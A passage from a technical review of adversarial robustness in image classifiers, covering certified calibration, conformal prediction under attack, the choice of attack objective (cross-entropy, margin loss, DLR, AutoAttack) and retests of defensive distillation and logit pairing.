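| SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| SmoothMix, with a one-step attack | 61.8% | 49.5% | 37.2% | 25.7% |
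| CAT-RS | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |

Both confidence-based methods do better than SmoothAdv at large radii but three or four points worse at radius 0. All of these results concern labels. A larger share of the votes extends the radius, but it doesn't make the probabilities the network outputs more accurate.

Smoothing itself lowers accuracy more than the choice between these methods does. With training on noise alone, accuracy at radius 0 falls from 76.6% at σ = 0.25 to 65.7% at σ = 0.5 and 47.1% at σ = 1. Mądry's adversarially trained network, which has no certificate, reached 87.3%. Using less noise reduces the loss but also reduces the largest radius that can be certified. With 100,000 copies, the procedure can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25, even if all the copies agree.

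*Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certified robustness and security, points out that the guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which runs the base classifier thousands of times per picture. If a developer deploys the base classifier alone to save computation, the guarantee does not cover it.

### Certifying calibration

Limits on the confidence of individual predictions do not directly limit calibration, so *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) combines them into a worst case for calibration over a whole set of predictions. The analysis covers only predictions whose label is certified at the chosen radius, so the attacker can change the confidence but not the label.

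Their simpler measure is the Brier score, here the average squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. An attacker raises it most by lowering the confidence in right answers and raising the confidence in wrong ones as far as possible. In the earlier example, with a confidence of 0.9, σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.22, the confidence can range from 0.80 to 0.96. The squared difference can therefore rise from 0.01 to 0.04 if the answer is right, and from 0.81 to 0.92 if it is wrong. Averaging these worst cases gives a strict upper bound on the Brier score.

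The expected calibration error is harder to bound, because over- and underconfidence can cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin covers confidences from 0.6 to 0.8 and holds one right and one wrong prediction, both of which the attacker can move anywhere in the bin. The Brier score is worst when the right prediction has confidence 0.6 and the wrong one has 0.8. Their average of 0.7 is 0.2 above the accuracy of 0.5, so the calibration error is 0.2. Setting both to 0.8 raises it to 0.3. The attacker can also move predictions between bins, so finding the worst case means choosing a bin and a confidence for every prediction at once.

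Emde and colleagues solve this problem approximately and call the result the approximate certified calibration error. The solver may miss the true maximum, so the result is an estimate and not a guarantee. The solver found errors up to about 0.2 higher than a gradient search did, which suggests gradient searches can badly understate the worst case.

They then trained SmoothAdv models further with attacks on calibration, still minimising cross-entropy, but on inputs chosen to maximise either the Brier score or the calibration error. The table compares CIFAR-10 models with nearly the same certified accuracy at each radius.

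| Radius | Certified accuracy | Calibration error, SmoothAdv | Calibration error, Brier attack in training | Calibration error, calibration attack in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% | 27.2% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 52.1% | 47.1% |

At the two larger radii, models that protect labels about equally well differ by up to nine points in how well they protect calibration. The comparison somewhat favours the new methods, because Emde and colleagues tried 16 settings of each on every starting model and report the best results. In a separate check, however, extra SmoothAdv training did not produce the same improvement. On ImageNet, the benefit was only 1–2%. At radius 0.5, even the lowest error in the table is 41%, which is too large for anyone to rely on the confidence scores.

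Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, avoid smoothing and retraining, so their method applies to the original network. For each confidence bin, they bound the gap between accuracy and confidence under attack by a sum of three terms:

gap without attack + √( ln(2/0.05) / (2m) ) + L·R

Here m is the number of pictures in the bin, and L is the steepest gradient of the confidence at any of them. At a radius of R = 0.1, a bin of 100 pictures with a gap of 0.05 and L = 0.5 would have a bound of 0.05 + 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.24.

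They tested the method on 11 medical image collections, including blood cells, skin lesions and retinas, under Gaussian noise and four attacks. On the eight collections whose test pictures resembled the calibration pictures, the bound held in 90–99% of bins. Two simpler baselines, which use the calibration error measured on altered pictures as the bound, held in fewer than half of bins. But the method's bound was loose, differing from the measured error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the two smaller vision transformers they tested.

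The method does not provide a strict guarantee, although Fillioux and colleagues call it certification. The gradient at an image does not limit how steep the confidence becomes nearby, and a network with gradient masking would get a misleadingly low bound. The middle term covers the error from a finite sample, but not the fall in accuracy when an attack changes labels. This may be why the bound failed in 9–10% of bins under three of the attacks on those two transformers, rather than the 5% the formula allows.

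### Conformal prediction: a set of labels instead of one

Conformal prediction instead returns a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In the simplest version, the developer sets aside some labelled pictures for calibration and chooses a threshold t so that the network gives the correct class a probability of at least t on about 90% of them. For a new picture, the set contains every label with a probability of at least t. If t is 0.15, output A from the three-class example, (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), gives a set of all three labels, and output B, (0.45, 0.55, 0.00), gives a set of the first two. Both sets contain the true label, although B's top label is wrong.

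The guarantee holds only if new pictures come from the same source as the calibration pictures, so an attack can break it. The attacker removes the true label from the set by pushing its likelihood below t, whether or not the top label changes. A developer can respond by attacking the calibration pictures too. This lowers t and restores coverage, the share of sets that contain the true label, but it also makes the sets larger and less useful.

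Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, measured this drawback by attacking calibration and test pictures in the same way. For networks without adversarial training, coverage stayed at its target, but the sets contained nearly every class. Without an attack, their sets averaged 1.03 labels on CIFAR-10 and 2.39 on CIFAR-100.

Adversarial training made the sets much smaller. The next table gives the average set size and the robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.

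| Dataset (number of classes) | PGD training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 2.5 labels, 47.8% | 2.5 labels, 50.5% | 3.1 labels, 48.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 14.3 labels, 24.9% | 12.2 labels, 26.3% | 15.3 labels, 27.4% |
| Caltech-256 (257) | 23.7 labels, 43.4% | 22.8 labels, 43.7% | 28.9 labels, 44.6% |
| CUB-200 (200) | 17.8 labels, 23.3% | 22.3 labels, 22.3% | 25.0 labels, 24.0% |

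MART has higher robust accuracy and larger prediction sets than PGD training on all four datasets. Its sets are larger partly because its coverage is slightly higher. Liu and colleagues say that TRADES often enlarges the sets too, but under AutoAttack it did so only on CUB-200.

The choice of attack makes a larger difference. For the PGD-trained network on CIFAR-100, the average set had 14.3 labels under AutoAttack but 23.8 under a 100-step PGD attack, even though AutoAttack is better at causing errors. This is probably because AutoAttack's standard version leaves a picture unaltered if the network already mislabels it or if every attack fails, while PGD lowers the correct class's likelihood on every picture. Liu and colleagues also tried an attack that maximises entropy, and the average set again had 23.8 labels.

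Two changes to the training loss reduced the set sizes. One penalises high entropy. The other gives more weight to pictures whose true class ranks high but not first, and it reduced the average set on CIFAR-100 from 14.3 to 11.6 labels under AutoAttack. Both lowered ordinary top-label accuracy.

Liu and colleagues assume that the developer knows the attack in advance. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) varied the attack strength separately in training, calibration and testing. They used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step. The table shows results for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with a calibration attack strength of 8/255 and a coverage target of 90%.

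| Training attack | Coverage, test attack 2 | Coverage, test attack 8 | Coverage, test attack 14 | Set size, test attack 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 8.0 |
| 4 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.4 |
| 8 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.7 |
| 12 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.1 |
| 16 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.5 |

In the first two rows, coverage falls when the test attack exceeds the calibration attack, but a stronger calibration attack can compensate. With a training attack of 4 and a test attack of 14, raising the calibration attack from 8 to 16 increased coverage from 86.1% to 91.9% and the average set size from 4.4 to 5.3 labels.

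The last two rows look best by set size, but they are suspicious because coverage rises as the test attack gets stronger, even though a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. The most probable explanation is gradient masking, meaning that these networks learned to resist large single steps but remain vulnerable to smaller changes. Qian and Xing did not run a multi-step attack such as PGD, which could show whether sets of one or two labels would still contain the true label.

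## Attack experiments that change only the objective

A robustness certificate holds for any attack objective, but the result of an attack experiment depends on which objective is used. Testers can measure this dependence by changing the objective while keeping the network, the perturbation budget and the criterion for success fixed. In nearly all such experiments, an attack succeeds if the network predicts a wrong label. When two objectives give different accuracies for the same network, the lower figure is closer to the network's true accuracy under attack, because every error an attack finds is a real error.

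### Why cross-entropy can stall

Cross-entropy is the most common objective. In terms of the logits it is

L = −log p(y) = −z(y) + log( exp z(1) + exp z(2) + … + exp z(K) )

Differentiating the logarithm with respect to the logit of any class k gives exp z(k) divided by the whole sum, which is p(k). The term −z(y) adds −1 for the correct class only. The gradient is therefore

∂L/∂z(y) = p(y) − 1

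∂L/∂z(j) = p(j) for every other class j

The attacker changes pixels and so needs the gradient with respect to them. By the chain rule, this gradient is the sum of the logits' pixel gradients, weighted by the numbers above. Raising the cross-entropy lowers the correct class's logit and raises the logit of each other class in proportion to that class's probability.

If the network is confident in the correct class, p(y) is close to 1 and all these weights are close to zero. The resulting small gradient is a problem only if the computer rounds the weights to exactly zero, because PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient and moves by a fixed step.

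Suppose the logits are (12, 1, 0) and the first class is correct. The other two classes together have a probability of about 0.00002, which is enough for a usable gradient. Multiplying the logits by 10 changes no predicted label, but it widens the gap between the top two logits from 11 to 110 and reduces the second class's probability to e⁻¹¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. Most networks run in single precision, a 32-bit format whose smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores both wrong classes' probabilities as zero. The gradient is then zero, and PGD has no direction to move in.

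The correct class's weight, p(y) − 1, rounds to zero much sooner, once the gap passes about 17, because single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. At gaps between about 17 and 104, the search still raises the other classes' logits but no longer directly lowers the correct class's logit.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published CIFAR-10 network with very large logits. Its cross-entropy gradient was zero at almost every pixel, and PGD found hardly any errors. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the same network, which labels 81.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. A 100-step attack on cross-entropy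 reduced accuracy only to 79.1%. Dividing each picture's logits by the gap between the top two before running the same attack brought accuracy down to 40.2%.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on ballots, reports zero gradients even in undefended models. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), the attacker could set every pixel to any value, so the true robust accuracy of a working classifier is zero. On one of the ballot classifiers, a cross-entropy attack still failed to reduce accuracy to zero after extensive tuning, and the researchers switched to a margin-based loss.

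### Losses based on the margin

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced that loss in 2017. It is the margin with its sign reversed:

margin loss = (largest wrong logit) − z(y)

The margin loss gives the correct class's logit a weight of −1 and the strongest rival's a weight of +1, however confident the network is. The loss is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input. With more than two classes, no single value of cross-entropy separates correct from incorrect predictions.

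Cross-entropy and the margin loss are more alike than their formulas suggest. Dividing the cross-entropy gradient by 1 − p(y) leaves its sign unchanged, and the weights on the logits become −1 for the correct class and p(j)/(1 − p(y)) for each incorrect class j. The weights on the incorrect classes add up to 1, so cross-entropy compares the correct class with a weighted average of the incorrect ones, while the margin loss compares it with only the highest-scoring incorrect class. If one incorrect class has nearly all the remaining probability, the two losses give almost the same gradient direction.

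Croce and Hein point out that the margin loss still changes when someone rescales the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle cause trouble again. They proposed the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −( z(y) − largest wrong logit ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the ratio, because the constant cancels within each difference. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant doesn't change it either, because the constant cancels between the numerator and denominator. Neither operation changes the predicted label. For a correctly classified input, the ratio lies between −1 and 0.

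| | Logits (12, 1, 0) | Logits (120, 10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability outside the correct class | 0.00002 | stored as 0 |
| Cross-entropy weights on the logits | (−0.000023, +0.000017, +0.000006) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Margin loss | −11 | −110 |
| Margin-loss weights on the logits | (−1, +1, 0) | (−1, +1, 0) |
| DLR | −0.92 | −0.92 |

The denominator also changes the direction of the search. For the logits (12, 1, 0), the DLR weights are about (−0.007, +0.083, −0.076), so the search mostly raises the second class's logit relative to the third's and hardly lowers the correct class's. DLR also needs at least three classes. *Busting the Paper Ballot* tests ballot classifiers with only two, so it drops the denominator, which leaves the margin loss.

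### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein used more than one objective. They first built Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. When the objective stops improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found so far. They then combined two Auto-PGD runs with two existing attacks and called the set AutoAttack.

| Part | What the search does | Uses gradients |
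|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | raises the cross-entropy within the budget | Yes |
| Auto-PGD on targeted DLR | raises one chosen wrong class above the correct one, for nine classes in turn | Yes |
| FAB | looks for the smallest change that causes an error, for nine classes in turn | Yes |
| Square Attack | tries random changes and checks the output scores, up to 5,000 times | No |

A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so one attack can make up for another's weaknesses. Across 49 networks, the cross-entropy attack fell behind the best attack on the same network by as much as 89 percentage points. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for targeted DLR.

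AutoAttack is still the usual reference attack. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) takes its robust accuracies from RobustBench, a leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Some researchers run a reduced version of AutoAttack to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits the FAB attack on the grounds that it is much less effective, and runs 40 steps instead of 100. The resulting accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's.

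### How much the choice matters

Croce and Hein also ran the same searches with each of the three losses. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Feature scattering is a variant of adversarial training that also softens the training labels. The last row shows a network that Tianyu Pang's group published in 2020, one of several defences later found to mask gradients.

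| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's adversarial training | 44.8% | 45.8% | 46.3% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 55.2% | 54.0% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled pictures | 61.8% | 60.7% | 60.8% | 59.5% |
| Feature scattering | 66.5% | 55.3% | 54.7% | 36.6% |
| Pang's network | 85.7% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Across the 25 CIFAR-10 networks attacked with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was on average 4.9 points higher under cross-entropy than under the margin loss. This average is misleading because most of it comes from Pang's network, and the median difference was only 0.7 points. The choice of loss changes the estimated accuracy by a point or two for most networks, but for a few it determines whether the defence seems to work at all.

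Attacks using cross-entropy found more errors than those using the margin loss on nine of the 25 networks. Mądry's network is one of the nine, which is a little surprising because it was trained on cross-entropy attacks. On six networks with an ℓ2 budget, the three losses gave results within about one point of each other.

Cross-entropy also beat DLR on defences with a random component, where the same picture can get different labels on different runs. Croce and Hein explain that an input just across the decision boundary may be classified correctly on the next run, so it helps to push the correct class's likelihood as low as possible. Cross-entropy's advantage was 0.6 to 2.8 points on three such defences and 3.5 to 5.4 points on a group of networks called JEM. Randomness can't explain much of the advantage on JEM. Croce and Hein note that the random component has little influence there,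 and the advantage was largest on the version with the least randomness.

### Networks with too much or too little confidence

Large logits make a network overconfident, which causes the rounding problem. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) found that low confidence can also distort estimates of robust accuracy. The study examined 19 published CIFAR-10 networks built to resist attack. On four of them, ordinary PGD with cross-entropy overstated robust accuracy by more than 7 points compared with stronger attacks. Two of the four were unusually confident on unaltered images, with an average confidence of 0.95. The other two never gave any class a probability above 0.51. Most of the remaining 15 were in between, with an average of 0.67.

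The next table shows robust accuracy for the four networks under Auto-PGD with different losses. Schwinn and colleagues designed one of these losses, Jitter. It rescales the logits to a fixed range before the softmax, measures the squared-error distance from the true label, and adds random noise so that the search tries more wrong classes.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | Jitter |
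|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident (Mustafa and colleagues) | 19.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Overconfident (Ding and colleagues) | 50.1% | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.9% |
| Underconfident (Jin and Rinard) | 52.3% | 47.8% | 21.3% | 7.5% |
| Underconfident (Pang and colleagues) | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.3% | 54.5% |

Schwinn and colleagues changed the attack on Jin and Rinard's network one component at a time. Rescaling the logits while keeping cross-entropy cut accuracy from 52.3% to 18.3%. Replacing cross-entropy with the distance measure made almost no further difference, and adding the noise lowered accuracy to 7.5%. Using five restarts and twice as many steps reduced it to 1.0%. The network had almost no robustness, although it had scored higher than Mądry's on a standard test.

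Schwinn and colleagues suggest that when all the probabilities are similar, the loss hardly changes from step to step. Spreading the search over many rival classes probably contributes too. For example, if a ten-class network has a logit of 0.2 for the correct class, 0.1 for the strongest rival and 0 for the rest, cross-entropy gives the strongest rival only 12% of the weight it puts on rivals. After Jitter's rescaling, the logits are 10, 5 and 0, and the share rises to 95%. But concentrating on one rival can't be the full explanation, because the margin loss gives the strongest rival all the weight and still left 47.8% accuracy.

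Confidence doesn't explain the results for Ding's network either. DLR doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, yet it did slightly worse on this network than cross-entropy. A wider search helped. DLR never made the network misclassify an image as a car or a truck, while Jitter caused misclassifications into many more classes.

Jitter gave the lowest accuracy on all 19 networks, usually by half a percentage point to one point. This was partly because Schwinn and colleagues tuned the amount of noise for each network on 100 pictures. Among the three older losses, the margin loss reduced accuracy most on 12 networks, cross-entropy on four and DLR on three.

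### When the two parts of the margin conflict

The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two parts, one that raises the logit of the strongest wrong class and one that lowers the logit of the correct class. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a weakness of this loss that appears when the two parts point in opposite directions and one is much larger.

In one example, the input is a single value that starts at 0, and the attacker may move it by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers the correct class's logit steeply at first, while moving left raises the rival class's logit more gently. An attack on the margin loss follows the steeper slope and ends at +2, where the predicted label is still correct. The network misclassifies the input at −2, which an attack that only raised the rival's logit would have found.

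The Margin Decomposition attack therefore works in two stages. For the first 20 steps it uses only one of the two parts of the margin loss, switching parts at each restart. For the remaining 80 steps it uses the full loss. For CIFAR-10 networks and a budget of 8/255, the table compares this attack with PGD on cross-entropy and with the best of four standard attacks.

| Training method | PGD, cross-entropy | Best of four standard attacks | Margin Decomposition |
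|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's adversarial training | 45.3% | 45.3% | 44.7% |
| TRADES | 55.0% | 53.7% | 52.7% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.1% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Feature scattering | 69.4% | 44.9% | 42.2% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.6% | 46.3% | 39.9% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.2% | 44.7% | 39.4% |

Under PGD, the last four networks look far better than Mądry's, but under Margin Decomposition only adversarial interpolation matches it. Of the 17 networks tested, six lost at least 2 points more to Margin Decomposition than to the best standard attack.

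Not all of this comes from the objective, because the step sizes also differ. Margin Decomposition starts with steps of twice the budget, while the PGD it is compared with takes steps of a tenth of the budget. Croce and Hein report that, on feature scattering, plain PGD with cross-entropy left 66.8% accuracy with steps of a quarter of the budget and 57.3% with steps of twice the budget.

A better-controlled comparison uses SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. Ma and colleagues ran it on 1,000 pictures with and without their two-stage losses, keeping the other settings the same. The two-stage losses raised the share of successful attacks from 25% to 40% on adversarial interpolation, from 28% to 46% on feature scattering and from 38% to 49% on sensible adversarial training.

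Ma and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without label smoothing, and they attribute much of the imbalance to it. Ordinary training sets the target probability of the correct class to 1. Label smoothing divides part of that probability equally among the other classes, which discourages high confidence.

| Training | PGD | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
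| Ordinary with label smoothing | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 45.3% | 44.7% |
| Adversarial with label smoothing | 51.2% | 44.5% |

Smoothing adds 6 to 11 points of robustness in the PGD column but none in the other column. The researchers argue that smoothing evens out the logits of the incorrect classes, so they change little when the pixels change and the correct class's part of the gradient dominates. Sensible adversarial training, which stops altering a training image once the correct class's likelihood falls to a set level such as 0.7, also produced imbalanced gradients.

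The usual checks for gradient masking don't catch this problem. Gradient masking can often be detected when single-step attacks beat longer ones, random guesses find errors that PGD missed, or an attack with no limit on perturbation size fails. Ma and colleagues ran five such checks on the four most affected networks, and none detected it. Running PGD for 400 steps from 100 starting points lowered accuracy on adversarial interpolation only from 72.5% to 70.7%.

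Targeting each wrong class in turn is much more effective. The targeted DLR attack in AutoAttack lowered the same network's accuracy to 37.5%. On all 17 networks, AutoAttack came within 0.4 points of an ensemble that includes Margin Decomposition. Imbalanced gradients are therefore mainly a problem for people who rely on a single untargeted attack.

### The gap on stronger networks

The networks in these experiments date from 2021 or earlier, and several had flaws that later defences avoided. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran the same comparison on 29 networks from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard. They also tested a new loss, the probability margin, which is the highest probability assigned to any wrong class minus p(y). The table gives the median number of points by which cross-entropy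 overstated robust accuracy compared with each alternative. The first two comparisons use Auto-PGD for both losses and change only the loss.

| Dataset (networks) | Compared with margin loss | Compared with probability margin | Compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (8) | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| ImageNet (11) | −0.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

On ImageNet, cross-entropy found slightly more errors than the margin loss on six of the 11 networks. The result also depends on the search method, since cross-entropy did so on only three networks with ordinary PGD.

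The probability margin beat the other losses on all 29 networks. Its gradient is a weighted mix of two cross-entropy gradients, one that lowers the likelihood of the correct class and one that raises the likelihood of the most likely wrong class. Like cross-entropy, it stalls when the network is very confident, so its success suggests that few pictures cause stalling on these networks. With a two-stage search like that of Ma and colleagues, it came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on every network.

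The gap is now usually small, but it can still change a ranking. A CIFAR-10 model labelled "Mixing" had the highest accuracy of the ten under cross-entropy, at 74.6%, but came third under AutoAttack, with 68.1%. An ImageNet model with the same label had the largest gap of all, 7.7 points between cross-entropy and the margin loss.

Yu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to rounding errors. At every step, they rescale each image's logits to minimize rounding error relative to the gradient, then raise cross-entropy as usual. On 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks they tested with a budget of 8/255, this lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points compared with plain cross-entropy. The difference was 39 points on the fifteenth, the network with very large logits.

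Rounding clearly explains the 39 points, but it probably doesn't explain the rest. At an average confidence of 0.67, as in most of the networks that Schwinn and colleagues examined, single precision can easily represent the probabilities. Rescaling also changes the relative weights of the competing classes, which could matter more than rounding. The optimal scale improved on a simple fixed one by at most 0.2 points on these 15 networks. Running plain cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two explanations.

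All these comparisons measure an attack's success by counting wrong labels, and the best objective depends on that criterion. An attack meant to find how low the correct class's likelihood can go should search with cross-entropy, and use rescaled logits or a margin loss only to find better starting points. Testing language models by the likelihood of one fixed target text can also misstate their robustness.

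The average loss under attack is a poor guide to the error rate. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares two adversarially trained networks whose average cross-entropy after 20 PGD steps differed by only 0.052, with one at 0.388, while their robust accuracies differed by almost 60 points. However, the losses and the accuracies cannot describe the same attacked pictures. The weaker network kept only 8.35% accuracy, and each misclassified picture has a loss of at least 0.69, so its average loss on those pictures must have been at least 0.64, which is higher than either reported loss. The reported losses probably come from a smaller budget or a weaker attack. Networks with similar average losses could still, in principle, differ greatly in accuracy, because an average loss of 0.4 is compatible with any error rate from zero to about 58%.

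## Retests of defences that reshaped confidence

Between 2015 and 2019, researchers proposed several defences that changed the size of a network's logits, and so its confidence. The first tests showed large gains in accuracy under attack, but most of these gains disappeared when other researchers attacked the defences with a different objective or a longer search. These defences are now of historical interest, but the error behind them recurs. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, deliberately reproduced it in text classifiers by changing only the temperature.

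### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training two networks of the same size, one after the other. The developer trains the first network at a high temperature T and records the probabilities it gives for each training picture. For a handwritten seven, these "soft labels" might be 80% "seven" and 20% "one". The developer then trains the second network on the soft labels, also at temperature T, but runs it at temperature 1 after training. The aim was a smoother model, whose output would change less when a picture changes slightly.

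One test of defensive distillation used an attack that alters as few pixels as possible. The attack repeatedly picks the two pixels that would most shift the network towards a wrong class chosen by the attacker and sets them to fully on or fully off, until it succeeds or has changed 112 pixels. Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

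In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* why the first attack had failed. During training the softmax divides the logits by T, so the network compensates by learning logits about T times larger, which stay large when the temperature returns to 1. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. With logits that large, most probabilities round to 0 or 1, and the gradient vanishes for the reason given in the previous section.

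Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the distillation temperature T before computing the gradient and slightly changed how the attack picks pixels. Against a distilled network, the modified attack reached the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of MNIST pictures, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels. They note that the comparison is not quite fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

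Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), used attacks with objectives based on the logits. These succeeded on every image under each of the three measures of change that the attacker tried to keep small. The paper also tested the effect of the distillation temperature. Papernot and colleagues had seen attacks' success rate on MNIST fall from 91% at T = 1 to 0.5% at T = 100. With the new attack, the correlation between the temperature and the average change needed to fool the network was −0.05.

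On CIFAR-10, distillation did raise the average ℓ2 norm of an attacker's successful changes from 0.33 to 0.60. Both figures are far below 1.74, the norm of changing every pixel value by the usual budget of 8 out of 255, so the increase offers no protection at that budget. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a variant.

### Adversarial logit pairing

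Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a term to adversarial training that penalises any difference between the logits of a picture x and those of its attacked version x′:

training loss = cross-entropy + λ · (average of ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²)

The weight λ sets how strong the pairing penalty is. Adversarial training alone pushes both versions of a picture towards the right label, and the penalty also pushes their logits closer together. On ImageNet, with a budget of 16 out of 255, the network trained with the penalty kept 27.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone. Each attack targeted a specific wrong class and took at most 10 steps.

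Kannan and colleagues also tried two methods that need no attacked pictures and so take less computation. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two random training pictures, usually from different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both worked best with Gaussian noise added to the training pictures. On MNIST, logit squeezing kept 86.4% accuracy under PGD, not far below the 93.2% of adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues were surprised that random pairs worked, and suspected that smaller logits and less overconfidence were responsible. In hindsight, this success was a reason to doubt the defence, since a random pair of unaltered pictures contains no information about what an attacker can do.

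Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model gave the attacker's chosen wrong class on 98.6% of pictures. An undefended network did about as badly, so the pairing term had only slowed the attacker's search.

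Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but replied that their published figures came from different models, which they had not released. The released model had also learned its labels only from unaltered pictures, whereas they mainly recommended a mixture of unaltered and attacked pictures.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested that mixture too. They trained most of the models themselves and searched over step sizes, numbers of steps and random starting points. The table compares a standard PGD attack with the strongest one they ran. The budgets, out of 255, are 76.5 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, which is twice the usual budget for that dataset.

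| Training method | MNIST, standard | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, labels from unaltered pictures | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training on half the pictures | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| The same with logit pairing | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
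| Adversarial training on all pictures | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| The same with logit pairing | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

The two low-compute methods provide almost no robustness. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing appeared more robust than every form of adversarial training under the standard attack, but it was less robust than all of them under the strongest attack.

Adversarial logit pairing kept most of its accuracy on MNIST and beat half-and-half adversarial training by about 3 points on CIFAR-10, but adding it to full adversarial training gave no reliable improvement. Mosbach and colleagues used 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or two could be chance. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the accuracy of a released model that Kannan and colleagues had fine-tuned fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Pairing raised the accuracy of half-and-half adversarial training there from 9.4%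 to 13.5%, but full adversarial training without pairing reached 16.3%.

The attack's starting point mattered because the loss around a picture had many local peaks. Mosbach and colleagues attacked single MNIST pictures from 10,000 random starts and recorded the cross-entropy each attack reached. For some pictures, only a few starts got above 2.30, which guarantees an error when there are ten classes.

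### Logit squeezing and label smoothing

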